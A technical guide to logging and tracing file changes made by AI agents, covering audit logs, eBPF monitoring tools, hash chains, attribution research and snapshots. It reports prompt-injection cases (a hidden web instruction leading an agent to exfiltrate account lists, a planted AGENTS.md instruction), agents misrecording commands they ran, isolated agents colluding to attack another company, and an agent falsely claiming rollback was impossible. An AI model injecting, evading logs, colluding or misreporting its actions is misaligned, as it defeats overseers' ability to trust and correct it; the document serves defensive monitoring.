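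Vendors' logs also have omissions that are not obvious from the list of events. Some services combine one user's repeated reads or edits over several hours into a single entry. Deleting a folder may produce an entry for the folder but not for every file in it. Entries can take minutes to hours to appear, so an early search may find nothing. An assistant built into the service may answer from a search index without opening the file in the ordinary way, and vendors have sometimes failed to log such reads. A missing entry is therefore weaker evidence than a recorded one.

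### Joining the entries

Software can connect the three logs if the harness prepares for it while the run is in progress:

1. When Ana makes her request, the harness creates a run identifier and stores it with her name and her exact words.
2. For each tool call, it records the call's identifier, the sub-agent, and the start and end times. If the call starts a new process, it records that process's ID as well.
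3. Joining software starts from that process and uses the system's process-creation entries to find its children, their children and so on. This is the process tree.
4. It assigns every file entry from those processes to the tool call.
5. It finds the matching entry in the storage service by the session name if there is one, and otherwise by account, path and time.

For clean.py, the software would trace the harness's entry to a shell, then to Python, and then to 340 deletions. The process tree cannot show which sub-agent made the 60 moves, because the file tool works inside the harness's own process, which both sub-agents share. But the harness recorded the path of each moved file, so the software can match the moves to the harness's entries by path and time.

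A process ID reliably identifies a process only when combined with the computer's name and the process's start time. Matching records by time alone works poorly when two sub-agents are working at once, and matching across computers requires their clocks to agree closely. Steve Grubb, who wrote the Linux audit system's manual pages, explains that each login has a unique session number, which new processes inherit. If a harness opens a new login session for each run, the session number in every audit entry identifies the run.

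Microsoft's Defender security software gained a preview feature in June 2026 that recognises more than 20 kinds of agents on Windows and macOS computers. In *The next frontier in endpoint security*, Shteinberg (2026) writes that analysts can compare the agents' activity with records of processes, files and identities, but he doesn't describe a record that connects a particular file change with a particular instruction.

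### Three research tools for Linux

eBPF is a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, which checks that they are safe before running them. Researchers have used it to watch agents without changing the agents' software.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attaches such programs at two points, the encryption library that the agent uses to communicate with its model and the kernel. It copies text in the library before encryption and after decryption. It also records kernel events such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a network, and keeps only those from the agent's process and its descendants. It links each model response to later actions using the process tree, a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response, and any file names or commands that occur in both. A second model checks the combined record for suspicious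 behaviour.

The researchers measured the delay with Claude Code on three programming tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, the tasks took 0.4% to 4.9% longer, averaging 2.9%. There is much less evidence on detection. In one test, an agent building a software project followed a link to a web page with a hidden instruction, then sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the record a high attack score. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the tool misses attacks or raises false alarms. The system calls they name do not include deletion, so anyone considering the tool for Ana's problem would first need to test whether it records deletions.

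AgentSight also loses track of delayed actions. If an agent schedules a script for midnight, the system's scheduler runs it outside the agent's process tree, long after the agent has finished. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by assigning a number to each exchange with the model. A process carries the number of the exchange that led to it. When that process writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the number for that file in the kernel's memory and passes it to any program that later opens the file.

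The researchers tested this on two attacks. In one, an agent scheduled a script that later gave an attacker control of the computer. In the other, one session planted an instruction in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe traced both attacks back to the exchanges that caused them. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would have failed on both, but they leave a direct comparison to future work. They also have not measured how often their numbers spread to unrelated programs or fail to reach related ones.

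The extra tracking takes time. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%, compared with 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% for AgentSight on the same computer. Each figure is an average of five runs, and differences of about a percentage point may be chance. With its tracking turned off, AgentLoupe appeared to make one task 0.1% faster than it was without monitoring.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks only files and processes, without reading prompts. In the researchers' test, a script started by an agent wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program then read it. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's own software reports, could not trace the chain past the file. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions recovered the whole chain in all 30 of its runs on each of two computers. The researchers designed the task to produce this chain, so the result shows that the tool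 works consistently, but not that it would find an unexpected chain. Agent-Warden slowed an artificial workload by 0.2% to 3.5%.

Agent-Warden misses file access through io_uring and memory mapping, and its file labels disappear when the computer restarts. The lost labels weaken its tracking of delayed actions, which it was built to follow, because a job scheduled for next week may well run after a restart. Ana's deletions happened within minutes and inside the agent's process tree, so ordinary audit rules and a good harness log would be enough to trace them.

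### Recording reads as well as changes

A record of reads lets an investigator look for a planted instruction in the files the agent opened. Reads also matter when an agent may have disclosed something, even if it changed nothing.

The operating system and the harness record different information about what an agent read. Suppose the agent searches all 12,000 files for the word "draft" and the model receives only the 50 matching lines. The system log would list 12,000 opened files, while the harness log would contain those 50 lines, including any planted instruction among them. If a script read the payroll file and sent it elsewhere without printing anything, only the system or storage log would show that the script had opened it.

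The harness should keep the tool output exactly as the model received it, including any truncation. If the model received only the first ten pages of a document, an instruction on page 30 cannot have misled it.

### Network shares and synchronised folders

Many office files are on a company server, which employees reach over the network. The server receives Ana's account and her computer's address, but nothing to identify the process on her laptop that made the request. In the server's log, the access typically appears under the system's own process on Windows and under the file-sharing program on Linux, so the log doesn't include the agent's harness, shell or script.

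Combining the laptop's log with the server's can fill this gap. The laptop's log records the process and the path it used, while the server's records the account, the address and the server's own path for the same file. The software that joins the logs needs a table matching each shared folder to its name on the laptop, or it will fail to recognise "T:\drafts\plan.docx" and "/srv/team/drafts/plan.docx" as the same file. If the agent connects to the server with its own account, the server's log is enough to identify the agent even when the laptop's log is missing.

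OneDrive and Google Drive can keep synchronised copies of a shared folder on Ana's laptop. If an agent deletes a local copy, the synchronisation program deletes the file from the cloud too, usually under Ana's account. The cloud log then lists the synchronisation program as the client, and the deletion may appear there minutes after the agent acted, or days after if the laptop was offline. Only the laptop's own log shows when the original deletion happened and which process did it.

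### What a sufficient record contains

Two recent proposals describe what to record for a tool call. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) sets out minimum fields, including the credential, the outcome, a reason for any refusal, and a request identifier that links retries. It records the user whose identity the agent acts under separately from the person who approved the action. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample entry with the session, user, model, agent version, plan, tool, and version of the policy that allowed the call. The log should also include refused calls.

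For changes to files, a sufficient record needs these fields:

| Field | Usual source |
|---|---|
| Event identifier, time and computer | All three logs |
| Run, agent, sub-agent, and versions of the agent and model | Harness |
| Person, instruction and time of the request | Harness |
| Tool call, its arguments, and the contents or fingerprint of any script | Harness |
| Approval, with who gave it and what they saw, or the rule that made it unnecessary | Harness |
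| Credential or account | Operating system or storage service |
| Process, parent process and program | Operating system |
| Action and outcome | Operating system or storage service |
| Path before and after, and the file's own identifier | Operating system or storage service |
| Content hash before and after | Separate software, or the storage service |
| Files read earlier in the run | Harness and operating system |

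A content hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's entire contents. With a standard method such as SHA-256, files with different contents will in practice never have the same hash. Comparing a file's hashes from before and after an operation therefore shows whether its contents changed, which a log entry saying the file was opened can't show. If one of the 60 moved files no longer has the hash recorded after the agent moved it, somebody has edited it since, as Ben did with five of them. A hash can confirm that a backup is the right one, but the file can't be restored from the hash because it doesn't contain the text.

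Ordinary system logs don't calculate the hash, so something else has to do it before the agent acts. The simplest method is to hash the whole folder at the start of a run. If Ana's 12,000 files average 1 MB, that means reading 12 GB, which takes about 24 seconds at 500 MB a second. If Ben edits a file between the hashing and the deletion, its recorded hash will be out of date. Software that saves a copy immediately before each change can avoid this problem by hashing the copy.

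### One deletion, written out

The record below describes one of the 340 deletions. In this example, Ana had logged in to a Linux server and started the agent under its own account, "agent-tidy", with the audit rule above in place. All values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```json
{
  "event_id": "evt-0212",
  "time": "2026-12-01T14:05:12.731Z",
  "computer": "files-01",
  "run_id": "run-0417",
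  "instruction": {
    "from": "ana",
    "time": "2026-12-01T14:02:00Z",
    "text": "Clear out the old drafts"
  },
  "agent": "agent-tidy",
  "agent_version": "2.3.1",
  "model": "example-model-3",
  "sub_agent": "tidy-worker-2",
  "tool_call": {
    "id": "call-58",
    "tool": "shell",
    "command": "python3 clean.py",
    "script_hash": "sha256:b81e...",
    "started": "2026-12-01T14:05:10.204Z",
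    "ended": "2026-12-01T14:06:31.880Z",
    "approval": "not requested"
  },
  "process": {
    "login_user": "ana",
    "user": "agent-tidy",
    "session": 93,
    "pid": 48213,
    "parent_pid": 48211,
    "program": "/usr/bin/python3"
  },
  "file": {
    "action": "delete",
    "outcome": "success",
    "path": "/srv/team/drafts/budget-draft.docx",
    "file_id": 1840772,
    "hash_before": "sha256:5d1f...",
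    "hash_after": null
  },
  "reads_before": "run-0417/reads",
  "joined_by": ["process tree", "time"],
  "source_entries": ["harness:1058", "audit:771204"]
}
```

The harness supplied everything from the run identifier to the tool call, and the Linux audit log supplied the process, the path and the deletion. The "hash_before" value came from the hashing at the start of the run. "hash_after" is empty because the file no longer exists.

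Process 48211 is the shell that the harness started for call 58, and 48213 is the Python process that the shell started. That link is strong evidence that the call caused the deletion. The "joined_by" field records the basis of the match, so that later readers can tell a link through the process tree from a guess based on similar times. The last field identifies the original entries, which an investigator should check before relying on the combined version.

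### A day's logs from a busy agent

Suppose a company's agent completes 200 runs a day with 50 tool calls in each, or 10,000 calls a day. The number of system entries per call varies greatly. In the two attacks that Bao and colleagues staged, AgentLoupe recorded 165 and 126 raw entries over five exchanges with the model, or about 33 and 25 per exchange. Those entries included network activity and text from the model, so 30 per tool call is only a starting estimate.

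| Log | Assumption | Volume per day |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 10,000 calls, each with 4 KB of new text | 40 MB |
| Operating system | 10,000 calls, each with 30 entries of 1 KB | 300 MB |
| Storage service | 5,000 file operations, each with an entry of 2 KB | 10 MB |
| Total | | 350 MB |

That is about 128 GB a year before compression, which is easy to store. Ana's clean-up made 400 changes, so its system entries would take up less than half a megabyte.

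Saving the complete prompt every time the harness sends it to the model can make the total much larger. If each of a run's 50 calls adds 4 KB to the prompt, the saved prompts come to 4 KB × (1 + 2 + ... + 50), or 5.1 MB for the run and about 1 GB a day. Saving only the text each call adds preserves the same information in 40 MB a day.

The second is recording every read. One search through Ana's 12,000 files would add 12 MB of system entries, and one search in each of the 200 runs would add 2.4 GB a day, seven times as much as everything else combined. An administrator can reduce this by recording changes everywhere but reads only in sensitive folders. If the agent has its own account, they can also limit the rule for reads to that account. If it runs under Ana's account, the rule will also record every file she opens herself.

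## Tracing a changed file back to an agent and an instruction

At 16:00 someone notices that files are missing from the folder Ana and Ben share. The administrator has the logs described above and needs to get from a missing file to a cause. He should work in this order, because a running agent can do more damage and some evidence disappears within hours:

1. Stop the agent and anything it has started.
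2. Preserve the records.
3. Choose a changed file and find the log entry for the change.
4. Follow that entry to a process, a tool call, a run and an agent.
5. Find the instruction, and check whether the agent read any planted text before it acted.
6. Identify the person who delegated the work.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

Ana's agent finished at 14:09, but the administrator doesn't know that yet. A sub-agent may still be running, or the agent may have scheduled a script for the evening. He should revoke the run's tokens, disable its scheduled jobs and pause its processes. On Linux, it is better to pause a process before ending it, because a paused process keeps its memory and open files. If the process still has a deleted file open, the administrator can copy the contents out. He should also keep other agents away from the folder until he knows whether it contains a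 planted instruction.

Next he copies the logs and turns off automatic deletion of old logs, earlier file versions and recycle bin contents. The harness's records may be on Ana's computer. Kramer lists the folders that coding agents used in July 2026, including `.codex/sessions`, `.claude/sessions` and `.cursor/chats` in the user's home folder. Login tokens are often in neighbouring files, so a copy of the whole `.codex` or `.claude` folder may include working credentials and needs as much protection as a list of passwords.

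The administrator should hash each copied file, note who copied it and when, and work only on duplicates. He should not yet question the agent in its original session, because that adds text to the record and may cause the harness to shorten the older part. He should also wait to restore the files, since restoring them hastily could overwrite Ben's work.

### From a missing file to a run

Suppose he starts with the deleted file "budget-draft.docx". Searching by name alone could mislead him, because Ben has since saved three new files under the names of deleted ones. If this is one of them, the folder contains a "budget-draft.docx", and the latest entries for that name list Ben's account. The old and new files usually have different identifiers, but Linux can reuse a deleted file's identifier, so he should check both the identifier and the time.

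As in the earlier record, the audit entry links Python process 48213, through its parent shell, to call 58, which the sub-agent "tidy-worker-2" requested in run 0417. The administrator then lists everything the run changed, because people report only the losses they notice.

| Files | Who changed them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 340 deleted | tidy-worker-2 | 340 audit entries from a process that call 58 started |
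| 60 moved | tidy-worker-1 | 60 harness entries, which match the audit log by path and time |
| 5 of the moved files, edited later | Ben | Entries under his account after 14:09, and changed hashes |
| 3 new files with old names | Ben | Entries for their creation under his account |

The two sub-agents account for all 400 changes. The administrator can also check this by counting the files. If the moved files stayed inside the shared folder and nobody else added or removed any, the folder should now contain 11,663 files (12,000 − 340 + 3). A lower count would mean he has missed some deletions.

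The evidence for the moves is weaker than that for the deletions. The file tool runs inside the harness's process, so only the harness's log shows which sub-agent requested a move. If the log had not identified the sub-agent, the administrator would have needed to write "run 0417, sub-agent unknown" rather than guess from the timestamps. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) argues that a false attribution can do more harm than an admitted gap, because it may blame one agent for what another did.

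Their software links a command to a process only when exactly one of the processes it observed fits. In tests, it made no link when several fitted, as intended. But when the true process was missing from the data, it could link the command to the wrong one if no other process fitted. An administrator who finds a single plausible process can make the same mistake if the log missed short-lived processes. Wong and Chen's portable collector can miss such processes because it checks the computer only at intervals. It also made three test workloads take a median of 62.3% to 408.8% longer, so it is a poor substitute for the kernel's audit log.

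### Following dependencies backwards

Tracing damage back to its cause is an older problem than AI agents. In *Backtracking Intrusions* (2003), Samuel King and Peter Chen described BackTracker, a tool for finding out how an intruder had broken into a computer. It recorded which process started which, and which processes read or wrote which files. The administrator gave it a suspicious file or process as the starting point of a graph, and BackTracker then read the log from newest entry to oldest. When an entry described an effect on something already in the graph, BackTracker added the source of that effect, provided the effect came early enough to matter. For example, a file that the harness opened at 14:08 can't explain a deletion at 14:05.

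For the budget file, the graph would look roughly like this:

```
budget-draft.docx, deleted by python3 (48213)
  python3 <- shell (48211) <- harness
  python3 <- clean.py      <- harness
                              harness <- every file it had read so far
```

An agent harness may run for hours or days. The operating system records what goes into a process and what comes out, but not which input affected which output, so a tool that must not miss a cause has to link every output to every earlier input. If a harness searches 12,000 files before its sub-agents change 400, the resulting graph has up to 4.8 million possible links between a file read and a file changed. The graph probably includes the true cause, but nobody could find it among so many links. Researchers call this problem dependency explosion.

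King and Chen reduced the problem by filtering out routine events and starting from several suspicious objects, then keeping only the causes those objects shared. In Ana's folder, ten deleted files would all lead back to the same script. Later researchers divided long-lived processes into units of work, so that an output depends only on the inputs of its own unit. For an agent, one exchange with the model is a natural unit, and AgentLoupe, the research tool described earlier, numbers these exchanges. The division helps less with agents than with web servers, whose requests are mostly independent, because text the model received in its third exchange is usually still in its prompt in the fiftieth.

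A good harness log leaves the investigator less to read. In the search described earlier, the model received only 50 matching lines from the 12,000 files, so the investigator would have only those 50 to check. But such a log only lists events in order of time, and working out what depended on what requires a graph, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes software that builds such a graph from an agent's log of tool calls. Its developers call it preliminary because they had no benchmark with known correct answers and had not assessed it on very long logs.

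### The instruction, the planted text and the person

Ana wrote "Clear out the old drafts". Suppose clean.py selected every file with "draft" in its name. The administrator needs to find where that rule first appeared. If the main agent gave the rule to tidy-worker-2 before either of them had read anything in the folder, text planted in the folder can't have caused it. The main agent either misread Ana's request or followed one of its standing instructions, so the administrator should check those too.

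If the rule first appears just after tidy-worker-2 read a document containing an instruction to delete drafts, prompt injection is much more likely. This timing doesn't prove it, since the model might have chosen the same rule anyway. To test this, the administrator can repeat the run with and without the suspicious text, using a copy of the folder and no network access. Each version should be run several times because a model's output varies between runs. The storage log may identify the account that saved the document, but the account's owner may have pasted in the text without reading it, or another agent may have written it.

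The last step is to identify the person behind the run, in this case Ana, from the login identifier or the delegated token. The administrator should separately note who approved the deletions and who gave the agent permission to make them. Here the harness recorded that it requested no approval, so an accurate report would state that Ana asked for a clean-up and that nobody approved a list of 340 files. For an agent that runs every night, the administrator would look for its owner and for whoever last changed its instructions.

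### When the records can be trusted

An agent can often alter its own log, as noted earlier. A hash chain makes later alterations detectable. Each entry gets a hash that depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the i-th entry, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose someone changes the second of three entries to blame Ben. Anyone who recalculates the chain gets different hashes from that point on (the values are invented and shortened):

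| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tidy-worker-2 deleted budget-draft.docx | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | tidy-worker-2 deleted plan-draft.docx (now "ben deleted ...") | a93b | 04d7 |
| 3 | tidy-worker-2 deleted notes-draft.docx | 5f20 | e8c6 |

A person who can rewrite the whole log can also replace the stored hashes so that everything matches again. Keeping a copy of the latest hash somewhere the agent and its account can't reach protects against this.

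An outside copy is also necessary to detect entries removed from the end of the log. If someone removes the last 100 of 340 entries, the remaining 240 still form a valid chain. If the harness sends its latest hash and the number of entries to another system every minute, the administrator can tell that entries are missing, unless they were all written after the last copy.

A hash chain covers only the entries that exist, so it cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If the harness never recorded the 60 moves, its chain would still be intact. Comparing independent logs is the best protection against this, because the kernel's log would show moves that are missing from the harness's log.

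A chain also preserves entries that were false when they were written. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an example from tests at OpenAI in July. METR estimates that more than 7% of the agents' transcripts contained tool calls in which the agent ran a different command from the one recorded. METR describes the cases it found as small experiments that were easy to spot, but the harness had still recorded commands that didn't run as written. Records made outside the agent's environment are therefore more reliable than records made inside it.

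### The proposed IETF format

No standard format exists for agents' logs. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one that includes a hash chain. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and it has a single author and no working group's name on it. Sharif labelled it "Standards Track", the status he intends for it, but the IETF has not granted that status. The version of 19 August 2026 expires on 19 February 2027 unless he replaces it.

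Some of its rules would help with Ana's folder. When an agent splits its work into parallel paths, each path gets its own session and chain, so the main agent and the two sub-agents would have three chains with references between them. Each session should end with an entry containing a hash of the whole session, which Sharif recommends storing in a separate system that only accepts additions. For systems that EU law classifies as high-risk, the software must write an entry both before and after each change.

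Sharif also prefers that a separate program, such as a gateway, write the log, because an agent that records its own actions could omit some. That is sensible, but a gateway, like the harness, would at best record the command that started clean.py, not the 340 deletions.

The format has no standard field for the person on whose behalf an agent acts, or for the path of a changed file. A company that adopted the format today would have to add these fields itself and might have to change them later. To protect privacy, the format also forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in the log, which holds their hashes instead. The company would have to keep Ana's request in another system and could use the hash to confirm that the copy was genuine.

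### How METR separated 1,200 agents from the rest

METR's investigation shows how much can be traced from extensive records that weren't designed for tracing. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents that were meant to be isolated from each other. Many of them exchanged messages, and some of those attacked another company, Hugging Face. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research wanted to know which agents had exchanged messages and which had taken part in the attack.

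OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack. OpenAI later tried to find the authors of about 300 messages about the attack in this set and succeeded for only 25% of the messages, so a count based on the set would have been far too low. OpenAI then searched its transcripts from the relevant week for the name of the place where the agents had left their messages. This search found 1,196 transcripts, which brought the investigators' total to about 1,300 when combined with the earlier ones.

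To check whether this set of agents was complete, METR drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the author of each. It found the exact tool call for 93 messages and a likely author for another 6. METR concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the messages, although some transcripts were missing part of their contents. An ordinary company could run the same check by trying to trace a random sample of changed files and reporting the share it couldn't trace.

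The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack rests on weaker evidence. A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read all the transcripts and labelled which agents took part, and people could check only some of its work. METR reports that its AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including missing a large amount of data for one chart. Some of the agents under investigation also used GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled METR.

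The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to read a clock, and checked the method against exact times for 20 tool calls. This estimation is unnecessary if the harness records a time for each call, as in the earlier example record.

### What an agent says about itself

An agent's explanation of why it deleted files is generated text, based on whatever is in the model's prompt when somebody asks. The Replit agent wrongly said that a rollback was impossible, while the PocketOS agent gave an explanation that fitted the known facts but that nobody could verify. If the harness has shortened the conversation or the user has opened a new one, the model may no longer have the relevant text but can still produce a fluent account.

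Such an answer is useful as a lead. If the agent names a document that influenced it, the administrator can check whether the harness log contains that document and whether the agent received it before the deletion. He should not put the agent's stated reasons into his report as findings.

### Authorship marks in Git

Teams that keep files in Git have another source of evidence. Each saved version, or commit, has an author's name, and many coding agents also mark their commits, such as by using a special account or adding a "Co-Authored-By" line to the message. These marks depend on settings. According to *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code's users can replace its line with any text, and Cursor's users can turn its line off. Anyone can also type a false author name into Git, unless the team requires signed commits.

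Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, measured how much a search for only one kind of mark would miss. In the October 2025 snapshot of World of Code, an index of more than 180 million code projects, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code by searching for both its account and its marks in commit messages. Searching for the account alone would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Even the larger figure is a lower bound, because neither search can find a commit without a mark.

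*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found 7,786,771 commits on GitHub with Claude's co-author line over 13 months. This doesn't contradict the other count, which covers a different period and collection. But the paper assumes that every commit Claude Code produces has the line, which can't be right if users can replace it.

An agent's name can also be lost when programmers submit a series of commits for review as a pull request and the team then combines them into a single commit, as often happens. Khosravani and Mockus cite a dataset with 814,522 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, while their own census found only 843 Codex commits.

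Software can try to recognise an agent's work without any marks, but it isn't accurate enough to justify accusing anyone. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the marks and trained programs to tell agents from people. Given one commit of each kind, the best program ranked the agent's higher about 86% of the time. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits in the test, and with so few, the best precision was 0.332. About two of every three commits that the program attributed to an agent had no recognised sign of one. Much of the signal came from long commit messages. Claude Code's typically had 73 words and people's had 10, so a person who writes thorough messages would attract suspicion. The researchers suggest using such programs to choose commits for review and having agents record their authorship when they commit.

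### Asking a model to find the mistake

Even with perfect logs, someone has to decide which step went wrong. In Ana's case, the logs show that the sub-agent, tidy-worker-2, deleted the files. But the main agent may have made the mistake, if it told tidy-worker-2 to treat every file with "draft" in its name as an old draft.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can make this kind of judgement. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures by groups of agents trying to answer questions. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. By that definition, the main agent's bad rule would be the decisive error in Ana's folder, because a better rule would have saved the files the sub-agent deleted.

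The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for naming the step. The paper's detailed results show that these figures came from different methods, although its summary attributes both to "the best method". A model that read the whole log at once was best at naming the agent, while one that read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake it saw was best at naming the step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for the step fell to almost zero. Ana's run, with 60 moves, would count as fairly long.

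People also found the task hard. Three experts spent 84 hours on the 184 failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several reasonable explanations, so a benchmark with one correct answer underrates the models. In its tests, models did well when they answered several times and the researchers compared the answers with a range of human judgements. The objection seems fair for reasoning errors, but it doesn't apply to finding which sub-agent deleted a file, because that question has one answer.

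Newer models have improved the scores only moderately. *ReCast* (2026) reports that three models from 2026, judging step by step, identified the right step in 11% to 32% of cases on Who&When and a similar benchmark. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces how each error spread to later steps, then uses a model to judge whether correcting it would have prevented the failure. The paper reports that this method beat the best earlier results on the two parts of Who&When by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points. An administrator could use such a tool to decide which part of a long log to read first, but should personally judge which step caused the failure.

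### How long to keep the logs

The administrator can trace a change only while the logs still exist. Someone noticed Ana's loss within two hours, but a file that people need once a year may be missing for months before anyone looks for it.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Companies that supply or use such systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that tidies a folder of drafts would normally fall outside this group, so the logging duty doesn't apply to most file agents.

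These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Sharif's draft came out three weeks after the change but still has the old date. It also cites Article 12 for the six-month minimum, which is in Articles 19 and 26. Anyone who uses the draft as a compliance checklist should read the Act as well.

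Sharif recommends keeping records for at least six months for ordinary agents and twelve for high-risk systems. Storage is cheap enough for either, since a busy agent's records take up an estimated 128 GB a year. The contents of the logs are a stronger reason to delete them than the cost of storage.

### Employees' interests

An employee may ask an agent to improve a complaint about her manager or a letter to her doctor. If the harness keeps every prompt, her employer has a copy. The times of her requests also show when she works and how fast. A company that collects these logs to find lost files could later use them to watch staff, and employees who know this may switch to private tools that leave the company no record.

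In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an employer to have a lawful purpose for such records, collect only what that purpose needs and delete the records when they are no longer needed. The employer must also tell employees about the logging. Some countries add their own rules. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. Using AI to evaluate staff from their prompts would raise a further problem, since the AI Act lists systems for monitoring and evaluating workers among its high-risk uses.

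A reasonable compromise is to store the record of actions separately from the text of prompts and documents. The action record, with its run identifiers, paths and hashes, could last a year. The text could be encrypted and kept for a few months. The administrator would need a second person's agreement to open it for a particular incident, and the system should log each time someone opens it. This would let him trace Ana's deletions without reading her other conversations. However, if a planted instruction is suspected only after the text has been deleted, it may be impossible to identify.

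Deleting one person's text can also break a hash chain. Sharif solves this by replacing the deleted entry with a marker that contains the original hash, so the check can continue past the gap. But someone could replace an inconvenient entry in the same way and give privacy as the reason, so each marker needs a signature from someone authorised to approve it. Hashes can also reveal short texts. Anyone who suspects that Ana wrote "Clear out the old drafts" can hash those words and compare the result with the stored hash. It is safer to encrypt each run's text with its own key and calculate the chain from the encrypted text. The company can then make the text unreadable by destroying the key, without breaking the chain.

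## Saving the earlier state before an agent changes it

The administrator now knows which 340 files Ana's agent deleted, but he can't restore them from the log because it contains only their hashes. He needs copies from before the run. Saving a file before an agent changes it is called prior-state capture, and it can also reduce how often Ana is asked for approval.

| Method | What triggers the save | What it covers | How long it lasts | Who can erase it |
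|---|---|---|---|---|
| File version history | Each save of a file | Earlier contents of that file | Until a limit on age or number | Often anyone who can edit the file |
| Delayed deletion | A deletion through the service | Deleted files, but not overwritten ones | Usually days to months | Anyone who may empty the bin |
| Volume snapshot | A schedule or a command | Every file on the volume | Until someone deletes it or space runs out | The volume's administrators |
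| Copy-on-write layer | The agent's first change to a file | All changes inside the layer | Until someone accepts or discards the changes | Whoever controls the layer's folder |
| Hidden Git store | A prompt, a tool call or a risky command | Most files in the project | Often days or weeks | Usually the user's account, and so the agent |
| Protected backup | A schedule | Whatever the schedule includes | Often months or years | A separate backup administrator |

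### Version history and delayed deletion

When a program saves a document in SharePoint, OneDrive or Google Drive, the service keeps the old contents as a version that a user can open or restore. This works whichever program saved the document, so a user can recover a report that an agent has replaced with an empty page. But each file has its own history, so if an agent has rewritten 400 documents, someone has to find the right version of each, or return the whole library to an earlier time and lose everyone's later work.

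Services also limit how many versions they keep or how long they keep them. If a service keeps 100 versions, an agent that saves a spreadsheet 100 times while correcting its own mistakes will cause the service to delete the last version a person wrote. Users may also be able to delete versions. SharePoint's standard permission levels for editing include that right, so an agent using Ana's account normally has it too.

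Recovering a deleted file usually depends on delayed deletion. The service moves the file to a recycle bin and erases it later, normally after 30 days in Google Drive and 93 days in SharePoint. Railway now waits 48 hours before it erases a volume. If an administrator has turned on versioning, Amazon S3 hides a deleted file behind a marker and keeps its earlier versions until someone deletes them individually.

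The recycle bin on an employee's own computer usually doesn't keep files that a coding agent deletes. Windows uses the bin when someone deletes a file in File Explorer, but coding agents usually delete files with commands or scripts that bypass it, such as "del", Python's "os.remove" or, on Linux, "rm". Files deleted from a network share normally bypass the employee's bin too.

Delayed deletion gives little protection if the agent can also empty the bin. Wherever the service allows it, the administrator should deny the agent permission to empty the bin or delete old versions.

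### Volume snapshots

A snapshot is a saved view of a whole volume or folder at one moment. In ZFS, a file system with built-in snapshots, it works like this:

1. ZFS stores files in blocks and keeps a map of which blocks belong to which file.
2. A snapshot preserves the current map. It copies no file contents, so it normally takes only moments.
3. When a program changes a file, ZFS writes the new data to free blocks and keeps the old blocks for the snapshot.
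4. When a program deletes a file, ZFS keeps its blocks for the same reason.

Windows instead copies the old block elsewhere before a program overwrites it. With either method, a snapshot covers changes made by shell commands and scripts, including changes to files outside any Git project, but only on the volume it was taken from. A snapshot of a running database may capture it halfway through a change.

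Most organisations take snapshots on a schedule, but a harness can also request one at the start of each run and use the run's identifier as its name:

```
zfs snapshot tank/team@run-0417
```

If this volume appears on the server as "/srv/team", the administrator will find the deleted budget file here:

```
/srv/team/.zfs/snapshot/run-0417/drafts/budget-draft.docx
```

If the 340 deleted files average 1 MB, keeping them takes about 340 MB. The agent's account should not be able to delete the snapshot. In ZFS, an administrator can allow an account to create snapshots but not destroy them. Snapshots do not protect against losing the volume they are stored on, as PocketOS found with its attached backups.

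### Thirty days of changes on a 1 TB volume

Suppose a company keeps daily snapshots of a 1 TB volume for 30 days, and programs overwrite or delete 2% of the volume's data each day.

1 TB × 0.02 = 20 GB a day

20 GB × 30 = 600 GB

The current files and 600 GB of snapshots total 1.6 TB. The 600 GB estimate is too high if the 2% includes new files, because a new file takes up no extra snapshot space until somebody changes or deletes it. Hourly snapshots may need more space than daily ones, since a file that changes every hour can leave 24 old versions a day instead of one.

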